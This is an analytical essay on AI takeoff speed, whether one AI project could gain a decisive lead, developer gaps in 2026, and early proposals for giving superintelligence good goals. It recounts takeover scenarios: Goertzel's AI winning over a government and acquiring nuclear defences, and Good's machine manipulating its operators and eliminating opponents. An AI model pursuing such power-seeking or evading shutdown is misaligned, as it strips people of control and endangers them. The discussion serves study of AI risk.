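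More thought the size of the surge would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. He expected that one, or even a few, would not do much for the economy as a whole. He considered it most likely that superintelligence would come from linking people more closely with machines, in which case it could spread quickly and change would be faster. His main evidence was the history of office computers. Businesses had used them for decades, but productivity gains had become visible only in the few years before he wrote, as companies redesigned their work around them.

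Other contributors doubted that a superintelligence would depend on people for long. Vinge thought that superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology quickly, which would remove much of the delay in construction. Even without nanotechnology, he thought important parts of the world might change radically in a very short time, though he did not expect anyone to turn the Earth into a giant computer within days.

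Goertzel (2002) gave another reason to expect friction to weaken. He wrote that human inertia might flatten the curve of progress while people did the work, but would no longer seem to apply once AIs did most of it. This is convincing for software research, where one AI can test another's program without waiting for a committee, but much less so for building a power station, which needs land, permits and concrete whoever designs it.

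### How quickly businesses have adopted AI

AI developers have been selling general-purpose systems for several years, so More's argument can now be partly checked. Fortune, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), reported Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup, in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily, or about three in ten of those who used it at all.

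This is roughly what More would have predicted. Four years after ChatGPT's release, most businesses still don't use a technology that anyone with an internet connection can try. The gap between industries also fits his account, since a publisher, unlike a roofing company, already does most of its work on screens.

The figures would be less reassuring if adoption were about to speed up. Sandberg pointed out in 1998 that technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then much faster, and that newer ones tended to spread faster than older ones. Swedes nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, but by the time he wrote it was too common to impress anyone. Adoption by a quarter of businesses could fall on the steep part of such a curve.

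More was also writing about superintelligence. A business that rejects today's AI for making too many mistakes would lose that reason if the mistakes stopped. Its other reasons, such as the cost of retraining staff or a contract with an existing supplier, might last longer.

The adoption figures do even less to rule out the hard takeoff Yudkowsky expects, because it would not require widespread use of AI. He has said he mainly expects the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year, with no boom, until a superintelligence suddenly ends human history. AI could improve very rapidly inside a few laboratories while most people in ordinary jobs had never used it. Adoption figures are good evidence of how quickly AI changes ordinary work, which was More's subject, but not of how quickly AI itself improves.

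### Goertzel's "semi-hard" takeoff

Hibbard's post was partly a reply to Goertzel, who had written on the SL4 list three days earlier. Goertzel observed that a soft takeoff offers many chances for safeguards that a hard one does not. He himself projected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring, but he didn't say how long it would take. The year before, he had noted that people who believed in a hard takeoff disagreed about how long it would take, with estimates ranging from minutes to years.

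He was more definite later, in the blog post *Semihard Takeoff* (2014), where he wrote that an AI would take "a few years" to get from slightly below human level to massively superhuman. He also gave an example that starts earlier, in which an AI takes five years to go from toddler level to adult human level and five more to become superhuman. He thought a five-minute takeoff was pretty unlikely, because someone would probably notice if a subhuman system began ordering a lot of hardware or using the network in unusual ways.

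Goertzel imagined an AI of about human level that makes a fortune trading futures, wins over the leaders of Azerbaijan and settles there. It helps the country grow rich and build its defences, including nuclear weapons. Since the country attacks nobody, other governments have no good excuse to risk a war with it, and the AI keeps improving itself at its own pace. He doubted that a real AI would need such a plan, because he expected governments and companies to push hard to use such systems anyway, for profit and prestige.

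More and Goertzel both expected an early superintelligence to depend on human organisations, but More thought they would slow it down and Goertzel thought they would help it grow. They could both be right, since a bank might spend two years approving an AI system and then pay for a great deal of work on improving it. Goertzel also thought the most likely danger would arise during this period of dependence, because an AI that still needed human help would have to strike bargains, and some people would want its help in harming others.

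Goertzel's estimate seems to have changed little since then. In 2015 he agreed with Bostrom that the gap between human-level and radically superhuman AI would be years rather than decades, and significantly less than Kurzweil's sixteen years. According to Futurism's *Matter of Time*, he told a conference in 2024 that human-level AI would probably not arrive before 2029 or 2030, though 2027 was possible, and that it could then develop rapidly into superintelligence. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a 2025 reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he again put human-level AI around 2029 or a little sooner. He was especially worried about the period between early human-level AI and superintelligence, when job losses might lead to terrorism and repression in countries unable to afford a basic income.

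Goertzel also argued in 2004 that the speed of a change and its depth are separate questions. He used "Transcension" to mean a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind, which he said could happen even if technology advanced at a constant or slowing rate. He thought a fast change extremely likely, but a slow one could leave the world just as unrecognisable. The practical difference would be how soon people had to start preparing.

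### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson had appealed to the long history of economic growth in his 1998 post *Singularity*, and two years later he put numbers on it in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three eras of roughly steady growth, each far faster than the one before. Bostrom repeats his doubling times in the first chapter of *Superintelligence*:

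| Economy | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

The last row comes from dividing 6.3 years, about 2,300 days, by each of the two earlier speed-ups. The result depends on which doubling time is used for the present. In Hanson's model the world is still a mixture of farming and industry, so it has not yet reached the 6.3-year pace. His 2008 article *Economics of the Singularity* uses a present doubling time of about 15 years, which makes industry only about 61 times faster than farming and puts the next doubling time between three weeks and three months. Both present figures lead to a next doubling time much shorter than the two years he had suggested to Hal Finney in 1998.

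Hanson proposed a reason why growth might speed up again, which history alone does not provide. It takes about twenty years to raise and train a worker, which limits how fast an economy can grow however many factories it builds. If uploads or other machines could do the work, the workforce would grow as fast as factories could produce them. In 1998 he had already expected growth to spurt once people removed the biological limits on reproducing "human" capital.

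Hanson's estimate conflicts with More's view of physical construction. If the economy doubles every two weeks and most of the new output is physical goods, factories, mines and power plants must double about as fast. According to More, superintelligence would not bring such speeds unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology came first. Hanson's figures are easier to believe if much of the new output is software, or if machines can build copies of their own factories very quickly.

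Hanson's estimate is extraordinarily fast by the standards of ordinary economics but slow beside Yudkowsky's forecasts. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. If it doubled every 16 days, output would grow several millionfold in a year, and even if it doubled every three months, output would grow about sixteenfold. But the range Yudkowsky gave in 1998 for a whole takeoff easily included ten hours, in which an economy doubling every 16 days would grow by less than 2%. The same forecast could therefore make Hanson seem like a sceptic on the Extropians list and a wild visionary among economists.

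Three eras provide only two speed-ups, which is little evidence for a law. Economists infer the hunting era's output largely from rough population estimates because nobody kept accounts then. Hanson himself wrote that the pattern only weakly suggested a new era within the next century.

One way to test the method is to apply it to the past. Someone in 1700 who knew about the change from hunting to farming, and expected the next speed-up to be just as large, would have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by 246 and forecast a doubling time of 3.7 years for the industrial era. Hanson's figure for industry is 6.3 years and the actual recent pace is about 15, so the forecast would have been too fast by a factor of about two to four. That is a good result for such a crude method, and far better than assuming that farming growth would last forever. But one success does not establish much,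 and the method would not have predicted when the change would come.

The same history is a problem for anyone who extrapolates smooth curves, as Kurzweil does. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out that progress was much faster in the 1800s than in the 1700s, so someone who extrapolated from the 1700s without foreseeing the industrial revolution would have badly underestimated later progress.

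Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be far outside modern experience.

Hanson's next era might pass or fail this test, depending on how abruptly it began. Suppose that growth starts at 4% a year and the rate doubles every year until it reaches 128%. Output grows about 2.7-fold in the four years before the 128% year, so the takeoff counts as slow. If the rate instead jumps from 4% to 40% one year and 400% the next, output grows by less than 60% in the four years before the 400% year, and the takeoff counts as fast. Hanson found that the industrial revolution was a smoother transition than the beginning of farming, because industry worked alongside farming whereas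 farming replaced hunting. A new era that worked alongside existing industry would be more likely to give people those few years of warning.

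## Whether one project could pull ahead of the world

The speed of a takeoff doesn't determine how many projects take part in it. Suppose a university publishes a method by which any large enough AI can redesign itself, and every firm and government with a data centre tries it within a week. Superintelligence might then arrive in forty places at once within two months, which would be a hard but global takeoff. A soft takeoff could instead be local. Suppose one company improves its systems by 60% a year and keeps its methods secret, while its rivals improve theirs by 20%. No single year looks dramatic, but if they all started level, the company's systems would be about eighteen times as capable as anyone else's after ten years.

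Hard takeoffs still tend to be local, because a three-month head start matters far more in a takeoff that lasts one month than in one that lasts twenty years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that if a single project ends up in control, the outcome depends on whether its members know what they are doing, but if many projects advance together, it depends on ordinary political and economic competition, which nobody can steer.

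### Sandberg's conditions

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Sandberg discussed "dominant technologies", which would give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. People had suggested nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and superintelligent AI as candidates. Sandberg thought that a technology would have to meet four conditions:

- No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple responses such as hiding or infiltration.
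- Its owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone else from developing something similar.
- Its owner can detect attempts to do so.
- Its owner is clearly willing to use it to gain control, even if desperate opponents might hit back irrationally.

Nuclear weapons were his counterexample. The United States was the only country with them in 1945, but it could not enforce worldwide control over their development, and its monopoly lasted four years. Soviet physicists worked partly from American plans passed on by spies, and the United States learned of the first Soviet test only when its aircraft picked up traces of it. Yudkowsky often uses the same weapon as an example of sudden progress, since a country either has a working bomb or doesn't. Both men can be right, because an invention can arrive abruptly without giving its owner lasting control.

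Sandberg expected AI and nanotechnology to follow the same pattern, with plenty of earlier research, rival groups and prototypes. He also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in everything. As knowledge grows, people have to specialise, so a group would need experts in every field to advance in all of them, and would no longer be small. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was between a small nation and the entire world economy in size.

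An AI might get around that limit by running a million copies of itself, each working in a different field. Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence might also help its owner with the other conditions, by finding hidden laboratories or designing the next weapon. The nuclear comparison is therefore much better evidence about how secrets leak than about what the owner of a superintelligence could do with a large lead.

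### What Hanson and Yudkowsky predicted

Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about concentration at far greater length, in posts on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the live debate. "Foom" was their name for a hard, local takeoff.

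Yudkowsky predicted that at some point one AI would become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours. It would then quickly produce technology that would take people decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology. It might start as a "brain in a box in a basement". Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make growth much faster. But he thought the AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would improve one another, and that no single project could do all that work alone.

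Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed surprisingly well about which factors would decide whether one project could pull ahead. In November 2008 Hanson listed fifteen that affect how far the best of several competing firms gets ahead of the others. Leads grow when earlier wins make later ones easier, when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when the first firm to reach a valuable resource can easily defend it. They shrink when firms need inputs from one another, own shares in one another, follow common standards or cannot keep secrets. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added more. For example, an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet might then defend them against other AIs. He also thought that people racing for a "Holy Grail" would share less than scientists who expect moderate rewards no matter who comes first.

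Hanson applied the list to history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, the most unequal result possible. Farming and industry produced much smaller differences between winners and losers, which he attributed mainly to information becoming harder to contain. He thought this was a good sign for the next transition. Yudkowsky thought AI would be more like the origin of life, because he disagreed with Hanson on three points.

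### A few insights or a mass of content

A small team could pull ahead most easily if human-level AI required only a few clever ideas and an ordinary computer. Outsiders might then not notice anything until it was too late. In 2011 Yudkowsky put the number of missing insights at about ten, and said there might be only one or two important ones. In 2008 he had estimated that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's.

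Hanson thought that powerful insights into the design of minds were rare and that most of a mind's ability came from its content, meaning the huge stock of facts, skills and habits it had picked up. In the live debate, Yudkowsky argued that the design of their minds had let humans outcompete animals with a much longer history, and that no creature without that design could compete. Hanson later imagined giving some people a better brain design and leaving them isolated in a forest. He said everyone else would still outcompete them because everyone else would have a million years of accumulated culture.

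Hanson's favourite example was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to type common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. He admired it and expected serious AI projects to import it, but today's leading systems do not need it. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge of the real world. He said anyone could test this by replacing all its English words with meaningless labels and seeing what it could still do. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might hold too little information, or hold it in the wrong form.

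Hanson did better on hardware. He wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when computing gets cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously", which fairly describes what began a year later. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a long review of the debate written when GPT-4 was the leading model, cites AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that people usually treat as the start of the deep learning boom. Its main techniques already existed, but its developers ran them on graphics processors, which let them train a much larger network in about a week.

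According to a rough comparison in the comments on the review, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about 44-fold from 2012 to 2020, while the computing used in the largest training runs rose more than ten-thousandfold. Other commenters disputed the 44-fold figure, and one argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips. Even so, Yudkowsky's desktop estimate would have misled anyone who used it to predict where AI would come from. This holds even if, as he has since said, researchers spend so much on computing because they aren't clever enough to do without it.

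The evidence on how much AI needs human content is more mixed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his view, since the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson called it very slight evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. DeepMind's later StarCraft program was first trained on human games. Language models, which are far more general than either program, learn from a large share of everything people have written. If they are the better guide to general intelligence, the evidence slightly favors Hanson.

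Neither man's picture fits the result very well. Computing costs too much for a small project in a basement, but also for nearly everyone else, so a handful of very rich developers lead the field. Human text gives none of them much advantage over the others, since most of it is available to all of them.

### Whether improvements stay at home

A project with better ideas can still lose its lead if others copy them. In 2008 Yudkowsky saw little prospect of AIs exchanging what they had learned. The systems he encountered at conferences had such different designs that their builders would have struggled even to set up a common language for facts. He expected the same problem even between two copies of one system. If each copy saw an apple for the first time and formed its own concept of it, he argued, their later thoughts about apples would in effect be written in different languages. An AI could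 therefore change its own code much more easily than pass the change to an unrelated AI, so its gains would stay within its own project and compound.

Hanson replied that most new technologies begin in a confusing variety of styles and later settle on one that seems obvious. Early car makers tried steam, for example. He expected AI developers to use similar designs and borrow from each other freely once they found out what worked.

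The leading AI systems have converged on similar designs. Nearly all are neural networks, and most use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Improvements to the transformer help with speech, images and text. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson a clear win on both points, and adds that developers can sometimes merge two networks simply by averaging their internal numbers.

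Several commenters objected that averaging works only for networks that share an early stage of training, and that developers usually train a new language model from scratch instead of transferring knowledge from an old one. One commenter also thought the review had misread Yudkowsky, who may have meant improvements in how a particular AI thinks. In a modern system, most such improvements are in the trained weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour), not in the published design.

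These objections have some merit, but they bear more on how minds work than on whether one project could pull ahead. A rival does not need to transplant anything if it can reach the same ability another way. Developers can read one another's papers, hire one another's staff, or train a model on the answers of a better one. Hobbyists were already training models on GPT-4's answers when the review came out. Hanson was right that a leader's advances would spread to its rivals, even if Yudkowsky was partly right about why two AIs can't simply swap thoughts. But all these routes depend on what the leader publishes, sells or fails to protect.

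### Engelbart, apes and the atomic pile

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools and to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly take over most industries. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up.

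Hanson thought Engelbart's head start was about as good as a tool-building team could hope for, though Engelbart never claimed that he would take over the world. The tools did not even make the team radically better at improving them. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

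Yudkowsky answered that whether a project pulls ahead depends on how quickly its output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools did not change the engineers' brains, which did most of the inventing. Hanson said he did not see why AIs should build on their own successes any more than human tool teams do. Yudkowsky's distinction seems right, within limits. Engelbart's case is weak evidence about a machine that can do all of AI research, but rather good evidence about a laboratory whose staff still do the difficult parts themselves.

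Yudkowsky's own precedent was the human brain. Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives, but only humans build nuclear power plants. The human brain evolved for making hand axes and outwitting neighbours, yet it turned out to be general enough for reactor physics. He inferred that a modest change in design can produce an enormous change in power.

Christiano, who took up the gradualist side after Hanson, replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to produce technology. He thought simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at it, but evolution did not select for them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years before it opens a sales department. AI companies look for useful abilities all the time, so they should leave fewer large gains for one project to find by chance.

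Another difficulty with using the brain as a precedent for a local takeoff is that chimpanzees could not copy the human brain, because genes do not pass between species and chimpanzees cannot learn from human writing. Humans could learn from one another, so their inventions spread widely. The example therefore supports Yudkowsky's conclusion only if rival AI projects are more like separate species than like neighbouring tribes.

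Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor applies to the size of a project's lead as well as to the speed of takeoff, because two nearly identical systems can behave completely differently. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next round, a single neutron leads to about a thousand in all before the reaction dies out. If the average is 1.001, there are about 22,000 neutrons after ten thousand rounds, and the number is still growing. Similarly, a laboratory just past such a threshold could pull far ahead of one that was only 0.2% worse.

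*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives reasons to doubt that AI research has a threshold like this. Neutrons can escape or be absorbed, but discoveries aren't lost, so any mind that can keep improving itself at all is already past the critical point. People and machines can also share the work, so progress may speed up without a sharp break as AI goes from doing a tenth of the research to half to nearly all of it. Even if there is a threshold, a rival 0.2% behind may cross it a few days after the leader, and whether that delay matters depends on how much the leader can do in those days.

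### Whose predictions did better

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges each prediction by asking which man's readers would have been more surprised by what happened. Yudkowsky wins on Cyc and, more narrowly, on AI arriving before uploads, since Hanson had thought uploads slightly more likely to come first. Hanson wins on the importance of computing power and on the sharing of content and improvements. The paper concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, though a reader who weighted the topics differently might call it a draw or a clear win for him.

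Many of the commenters disagreed. One thought Yudkowsky had been more accurate about how soon AI would arrive and how general its designs would be, and Hanson more accurate about computing, capital and large projects selling their services to the world. This division seems fairer than a single score. Hanson expected machines to need a great deal of separate engineering for separate skills, which is hard to reconcile with a language model that writes code, translates and discusses medicine. In the original debate, Yudkowsky had said that nobody would get an AI to do human-level biology research unless it could also learn many other jobs.

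Yudkowsky has admitted that he misjudged the 2010s, though not in Hanson's favour. In a 2021 exchange with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, he wrote that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued for against Hanson. He took this as a warning that reality could be more extreme than his own position. That is a reasonable conclusion about the pace and breadth of progress, but it does not show that he also underestimated how far one project could pull ahead. A method that works unexpectedly well for one laboratory may work just as well for its competitors.

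Hanson has changed his position less. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later restatement in which he still expected a transition lasting roughly a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. He added that doubling times have stayed fairly steady because single innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy. If that remains true, one project is unlikely to overtake everyone, since its discoveries would have to outweigh those of all its competitors and suppliers combined. According to *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he considers it highly unlikely that a fast AI takeoff will end the world.

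The evidence so far covers only the approach to human-level AI. Even if Yudkowsky had been wrong about computing and Cyc had succeeded, that would not change what a machine would do once it could run AI research by itself. But Yudkowsky expected the gains to stay in one place partly because he thought AI designs would be incompatible and improvements could not be shared. Those claims have mostly proved wrong, so anyone who still expects a local takeoff needs different reasons.

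### Bostrom on turning a lead into control

In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of the world. It could be a tyrant, a machine, a democratic world government, or a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves. A country that is merely the strongest does not qualify, because others can still defy it.

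In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether an AI project could create a singleton by gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He thought two projects were very unlikely to go through a takeoff at the same time if it lasted only hours or days, but that several probably would if it lasted decades. For takeoffs lasting months or a few years, he thought either outcome was plausible.

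Bostrom's example of how one project might still win has two projects six months apart, each needing a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence. Each takes nine months to reach what he called the crossover, where the AI starts to contribute more to its own improvement than its developers do, and only three more months to reach strong superintelligence.

| Month | Leading project | Following project |
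|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human level | Six months short of human level |
| 6 | Improving slowly | Human level |
| 9 | Crossover | Improving slowly |
| 12 | Strong superintelligence | Improving slowly |
| 15 | Has been superintelligent for three months | Crossover |

The leader therefore has three months as a superintelligence before its rival's AI begins to improve quickly. Bostrom compared the two projects to cyclists climbing a hill. The gap widens when the leader passes the top and accelerates downhill.

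The example assumes that the follower learns nothing useful from the leader. If the follower could copy the leader's methods at month 9, it might reach the crossover in weeks. Bostrom thought that better surveillance might shorten the usual lag between rivals. But he expected some lag to remain, since a team that has chosen the wrong approach may need many months to switch even when it can see exactly what the leader is doing.

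A decisive advantage also has no effect unless its holder is willing to use it, which is Sandberg's condition about willingness. Bostrom thought that a government with a large lead might hold back because it was unsure of success, could not agree internally or disliked the likely consequences. A superintelligence that simply pursued a goal might have fewer such reasons, so in Bostrom's view a lead is more dangerous when an AI holds it than when the people who built the AI do.

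### The gaps between developers in 2026

Developers now release enough models for outsiders to estimate how far apart they are. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was not far behind, at 166. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Its eight-point lead over Google's October score is modest. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had found that the best closed models led the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, by an average of eight points, or about four months of progress.

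Open-weight models are useful for measuring how quickly a leader's abilities reach everybody else. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out a month earlier, since it grows by a day every day until a better open model is released. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

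How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55 in October, above Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53, and below only Opus 5.5 at 58. Open models do worse at cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found GLM-5.3, then the best open model at such tasks, comparable to closed models from half a year earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI testing body, AISI, had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

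Several companies are within a few months of one another, and copies or equivalents of their work are publicly available within half a year. In cybersecurity, the gaps seem to have narrowed, if anything, during a period of very fast progress. Hanson's side of the debate would lead us to expect this. Yudkowsky's 2008 account of incompatible designs gave no reason to expect followers to keep up so well.

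The figures cover only models that companies have released. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the gap between the best system and the best one outsiders can use may be larger than the figures suggest. That gap could grow quickly in a takeoff, because a company whose unreleased model was doing most of its research would have an obvious reason not to sell access to it. Rivals could not then train on the model's answers, and they might not know which improvements were possible.

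A lead measured in days also means different things at different speeds. Suppose that two projects improve at the same steady rate and one is simply behind the other. This table gives the leader's advantage, measured by how much design work its AI gets through in a given time:

| Time for capability to double | Advantage from a 7-day lead | Advantage from a 93-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.01 times | 1.2 times |
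| 3 months | 1.05 times | 2 times |
| 2 weeks | 1.4 times | 100 times |
| 1 week | 2 times | 10,000 times |

A follower 93 days behind has a minor disadvantage if capability doubles once a year, but no hope of catching up if it doubles every week. If growth accelerates, as it does when b is below 1 in the earlier formula, the same lag gives the leader a bigger advantage every month, as in Bostrom's hill example.

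The lag might shrink too, because followers would have AIs to help them catch up. If the lag fell from 93 days to two while the doubling time fell from a year to a week, the leader's advantage would stay at about 1.2 times. Some delays would be hard to shorten, such as the time it takes to build a data centre or to learn that a rival has found something. Nobody knows how much the lag would shrink overall. The gaps of 2026 show that followers can keep up with leaders who sell their products and whose staff still direct the research, but a takeoff might change both conditions.

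A leading project with a ten-thousand-fold advantage in design work would still have to meet Sandberg's conditions. It would have to find every rival data centre and be able and willing to stop the work there, including in nuclear-armed countries.

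## Giving the machine the right goals

The outcome depends on what the machines are trying to do, however many projects reach superintelligence and however quickly. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, did not think the simplest protection against a machine with a bad aim, switching off its power, was enough. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good imagined the machine recommending its own operators and advising its owners to pay them well. It could choose older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots, encourage people to ridicule its opponents, and finally imprison or execute them. A sensible owner might well follow the machine's early advice. Good concluded that people had to keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", just as they should with politicians. Vinge agreed in 1993 that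 physically confining a superintelligence would not work.

Good wanted machines to serve human beings, but he left open what that would involve. In 1982 he observed that philosophers were still nowhere near solving their problems after 2,500 years. He suggested that one option was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it for the answers. The young Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to act on its answers.

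### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 1998 Yudkowsky had two reasons for not giving a superintelligence goals of its makers' choosing. First, he assumed that moral questions have true answers, as questions in physics do. A more intelligent mind should be better at finding them, so its makers should give it only the provisional aim of becoming more intelligent. Second, programmers would have to write a goal in symbols, and the symbols might change their meaning as the machine rewrote itself. An instruction to serve humans, for example, would not protect people if "humans" came to mean robots. He thought a machine whose goals rested entirely on reasoning would fail more safely, because if the reasoning went wrong, it would have no goals left and would stop.

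He knew that the first assumption might be false. He wrote that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was a product of evolution that differed from one observer to another. But even if moral truths exist, the argument has a gap, because a machine might discover one and not care about it, just as a con artist can know what honesty requires and still deceive people.

Bostrom took the opposite view in the same 1998 exchange. He thought it was a mistake to expect a sufficiently intelligent being to "revolt" and take up a worthier purpose. Such a tendency was at most a law of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, though he could not imagine why anyone would build it. He thought a superintelligence would have its makers' values and keep them, unless they made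 a serious mistake. In 2003 he repeated the point with paperclips instead of benches. He argued that a machine with a friendly goal would not deliberately abandon it, just as a real friend does not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. He later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

Yudkowsky came to agree with Bostrom that intelligence would not supply good goals. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he had made a huge "philosophical blunder" about morality at sixteen and had not acknowledged the problem until he was twenty, which would have been in 1999 or 2000. The two still differed in emphasis, because Bostrom had treated unintended goals as the result of a serious mistake, while Yudkowsky now expected them by default unless the makers solved several hard technical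 problems.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated benevolence as something for engineers to design. He used "Friendly AI" for an AI that can make real-world plans and acts in ways that benefit people and do not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. The term describes outward behaviour, so the AI need not copy human friendship. He ruled out any method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because it would fail as the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

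In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, converts the whole solar system into a computer and kills everyone. He pointed out that the story is alarming only because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic telling it, knows at once that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. People have complicated mental machinery for making such judgements. He thought that if an AI fully understood that machinery, its designers might not need to compromise between safety and usefulness.

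He still thought the ideal Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was. In 1998 he had expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to be able to correct its makers, but now he thought the makers would have to build that ability in.

Hibbard objected in 2003 that only a mature superintelligence could apply the book's definition of friendliness, because doing so required detailed knowledge of most human minds. He asked what would guide the AI while it was still learning. Yudkowsky answered that a young AI should not act in the world at all. If it had to act, it should do what its programmers said, perhaps with a veto of its own. This answer is reasonable if people can tell when the AI is still learning, but in the hard takeoff that Yudkowsky thought possible, that stage might end before anyone noticed.

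### What people would want on reflection

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay proposed basing the machine's goal on what he called "volition". In his opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Someone who hands him box A respects his decision but does not help him. Fred's volition is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

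Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everyone and to much harder questions. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred were the person he wishes he were, he would reject the murder, so his extrapolated volition does not include it.

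"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. He also thought that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. If the wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should consult a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

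Yudkowsky preferred collective volition to a short list of moral principles because people have hundreds of different drives, and a list of ten leaves out the rest. An AI that cared only about protecting people from harm might take away their liberty. He also considered AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" with no right to a larger say than anyone else, and he thought later generations might see some normal practice of today the way people now see slavery. He therefore wanted the AI to be able to find out that its builders were wrong. Its first task would be to work out what procedure people would want it to follow, and the answer could be to replace itself or stop. On the SL4 list, he explained that the collective volition would make the decisions about the AI's own code, rather than being an outside client that the AI tried to satisfy.

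The scheme is even compatible with his 1998 position. If some moral argument is good enough to convince any open-minded person, the extrapolated people will accept it and the AI will act on it. If no such argument exists, the AI can still follow human wishes.

Yudkowsky had no method for doing the extrapolation. He admitted that a program with the right label could still replace Fred with a potted plant and interpret the waving of its leaves. He also said that the problem might be impossible, and that he might drop the idea within a year. But in a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he still wanted the considered views of the whole species to determine the AI's code, which he contrasted with just making an AI want people to be happy.

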